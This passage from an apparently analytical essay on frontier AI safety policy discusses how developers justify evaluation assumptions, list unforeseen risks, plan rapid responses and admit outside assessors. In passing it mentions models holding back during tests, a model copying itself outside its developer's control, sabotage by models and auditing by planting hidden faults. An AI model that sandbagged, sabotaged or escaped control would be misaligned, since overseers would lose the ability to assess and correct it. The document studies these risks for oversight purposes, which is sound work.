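Another approach is to make developers defend the list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, start from the inference behind most safety tests: the model failed at tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, so it is safe to release. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, identify three assumptions behind this inference:

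- **The threat model is complete.** Evaluators have considered every route to harm that the model could exploit.
- **The substitute tasks are valid.** A model that fails them couldn't do the real thing by some other method.
- **The testers drew out the model's full ability.** It didn't fail because they used it badly or because it was holding back.

They add seven more for companies that use today's tests to predict the dangers of future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

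Under the proposal, regulators would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. They would have to stop development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

Publishing the assumptions would itself change current practice, since only about a third of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed clearly state their limits. OpenAI's newer framework already has a limited version of this, in which the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning.

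The rule about stopping is far more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions behind high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability". If the ten assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each would need about a 99.5% chance of being true. The assumptions aren't really independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

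### Can anyone defend completeness?

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend the claim that their threat model for deliberate misuse is complete, because evaluators only have to find the routes to harm that malicious people could find. Experts in weapons or hacking can reasonably judge what a lone amateur would think of. The argument is much weaker if the attacker is a government with thousands of specialists.

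The two researchers think the assumption may be much harder to justify for AI systems acting on their own, because a model may find a route that no human has considered. They conclude that justifying it isn't feasible for future systems of this kind, since nobody can predict when a model will become able to exploit a route that evaluators missed. Their own rule could therefore halt the development of advanced autonomous AI. Someone who already favours a halt may welcome this, but a regulator who wants a standard that careful companies can meet would find the rule unusable.

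Developers who can't show that they have listed every risk could still argue that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe by any route. If it can't plan beyond a few steps or act without a person, evaluators don't need to list every plan it might make. Anthropic expects early safety arguments about sabotage by its models to rely heavily on such limits. This argument weakens as models improve, and by late 2026 the leading models could often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

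Developers can also restrict what a model can reach. A model with no connection to a bank can't misuse the bank's systems, whatever its motives. The developer must then show that the barrier holds, which is also hard but gives testers a specific target.

A third option is for the developer to state an upper limit on how common unlisted failures are, as OpenAI did in its registered prediction about GPT-5.4. Reviewers can check how the developer arrived at the limit and whether the auditors could recognise a new failure, which gives them much more to examine than a claim to have thought of everything. But the limit covers only ordinary use and fairly common failures, so it can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

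### Preparing without a prediction

If nobody can list every danger, companies and governments can also prepare for failures whose cause they didn't foresee. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha criticises the usual practice of predicting risks and then acting on the predictions. When predictions are very uncertain, people either argue about them without acting or rely on a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

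The alternative is robust decision making, which means testing a plan against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it breaks. Planners then look for actions that work acceptably in many of them. In this small invented example, a developer compares two plans, and the numbers show the harm in each future:

| What happens | All effort on listed risks | Some effort on rapid response |
|---|---|---|
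| A listed danger | 10 | 20 |
| An unlisted failure that people can stop by withdrawing the model | 100 | 30 |
| An unlisted failure that nobody can stop | 100 | 100 |

Rapid response leads to 10 more units of harm if a listed danger occurs, and 70 fewer if the failure is unlisted but stoppable. It is therefore the better plan if unlisted, stoppable failures are more than one-seventh as likely as listed ones. The developer only needs to judge whether the ratio is above one-seventh, not estimate a precise probability for unlisted failures. This helps because people estimated "other" so badly in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start.

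Mengesha describes several situations that current frameworks handle poorly because they treat each hazard separately. For example, a cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model might copy itself outside its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving the severity unclear. The frameworks have no explicit triggers for such cases.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each scenario. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut a system down. Companies with good plans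 might get easier access to public computing resources, while those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

The scenario library would be another list, but a response plan can cover causes that aren't on it. Instructions for withdrawing a model within an hour are useful whether the reason is fraud, sabotage or a cause nobody has listed. Nuclear safety and public health already have shared procedures of this kind. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain.

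Companies have reasons to resist preparation. Mengesha points out that the company pays for it while everyone benefits. Fixed triggers also limit managers' freedom, and false alarms damage trust in the system. No response plan helps much if the first failure is irreversible, so Mengesha presents preparation as an addition to prevention.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two agreements in late 2026 let outsiders see more than a prepared set of tests. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

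In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

The scope of an assessment matters more than the right to publish for finding unlisted risks. An assessor that agrees to examine sabotage may publish its full report and still omit every other risk. Wide access makes chance discoveries more likely. For example, the fourth cybersecurity incident at Anthropic came to light because staff were gathering transcripts for METR. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose which assessors to admit and negotiated the terms, and neither agreement lets a public authority widen the search.

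Anthropic's own policy also requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Reviewers must judge whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk. Anthropic doesn't specifically ask them which threats are missing, but they are free to name missing threats in public. Adding that question would take very little effort.

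### The case against an open-ended duty

One good reason to keep legal duties narrow is that an inspector can check whether a company ran a specified test much more easily than whether it searched properly for something nobody can describe. If two companies report finding nothing, one may have searched for months and the other for an afternoon. Anthropic concedes that its own flexible standards have a related problem, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

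An open-ended duty could also take effort away from the worst known dangers. OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks get the attention they deserve, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Testing duties can also displace better work. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this led teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. It changed the interval to six months in October 2024. Because the displaced work included improving the test methods, this example also counts against rigid duties to repeat listed tests.

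How much a small search for unlisted risks weakens testing for known ones depends on which resource is scarce. If a company has 3,000 test runs for one danger and moves 10% of them to open-ended testing, the upper limit it can put on the failure rate if it sees no failures rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. Losing a tenth of a biosecurity expert's time might matter far more, because few people can do that work.

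Regulators could make the duty easier to audit by specifying the effort required instead of the result. They could require a company to spend a minimum number of hours searching, include testers it doesn't usually work with, and publish a record of the risks it considered and rejected. They could also plant hidden faults in a model, as in the AuditBench study, and count how many the company finds. A company that found only one in ten could hardly claim that its search was adequate. A high score would be less conclusive, because the test would include only faults that someone had already thought of.
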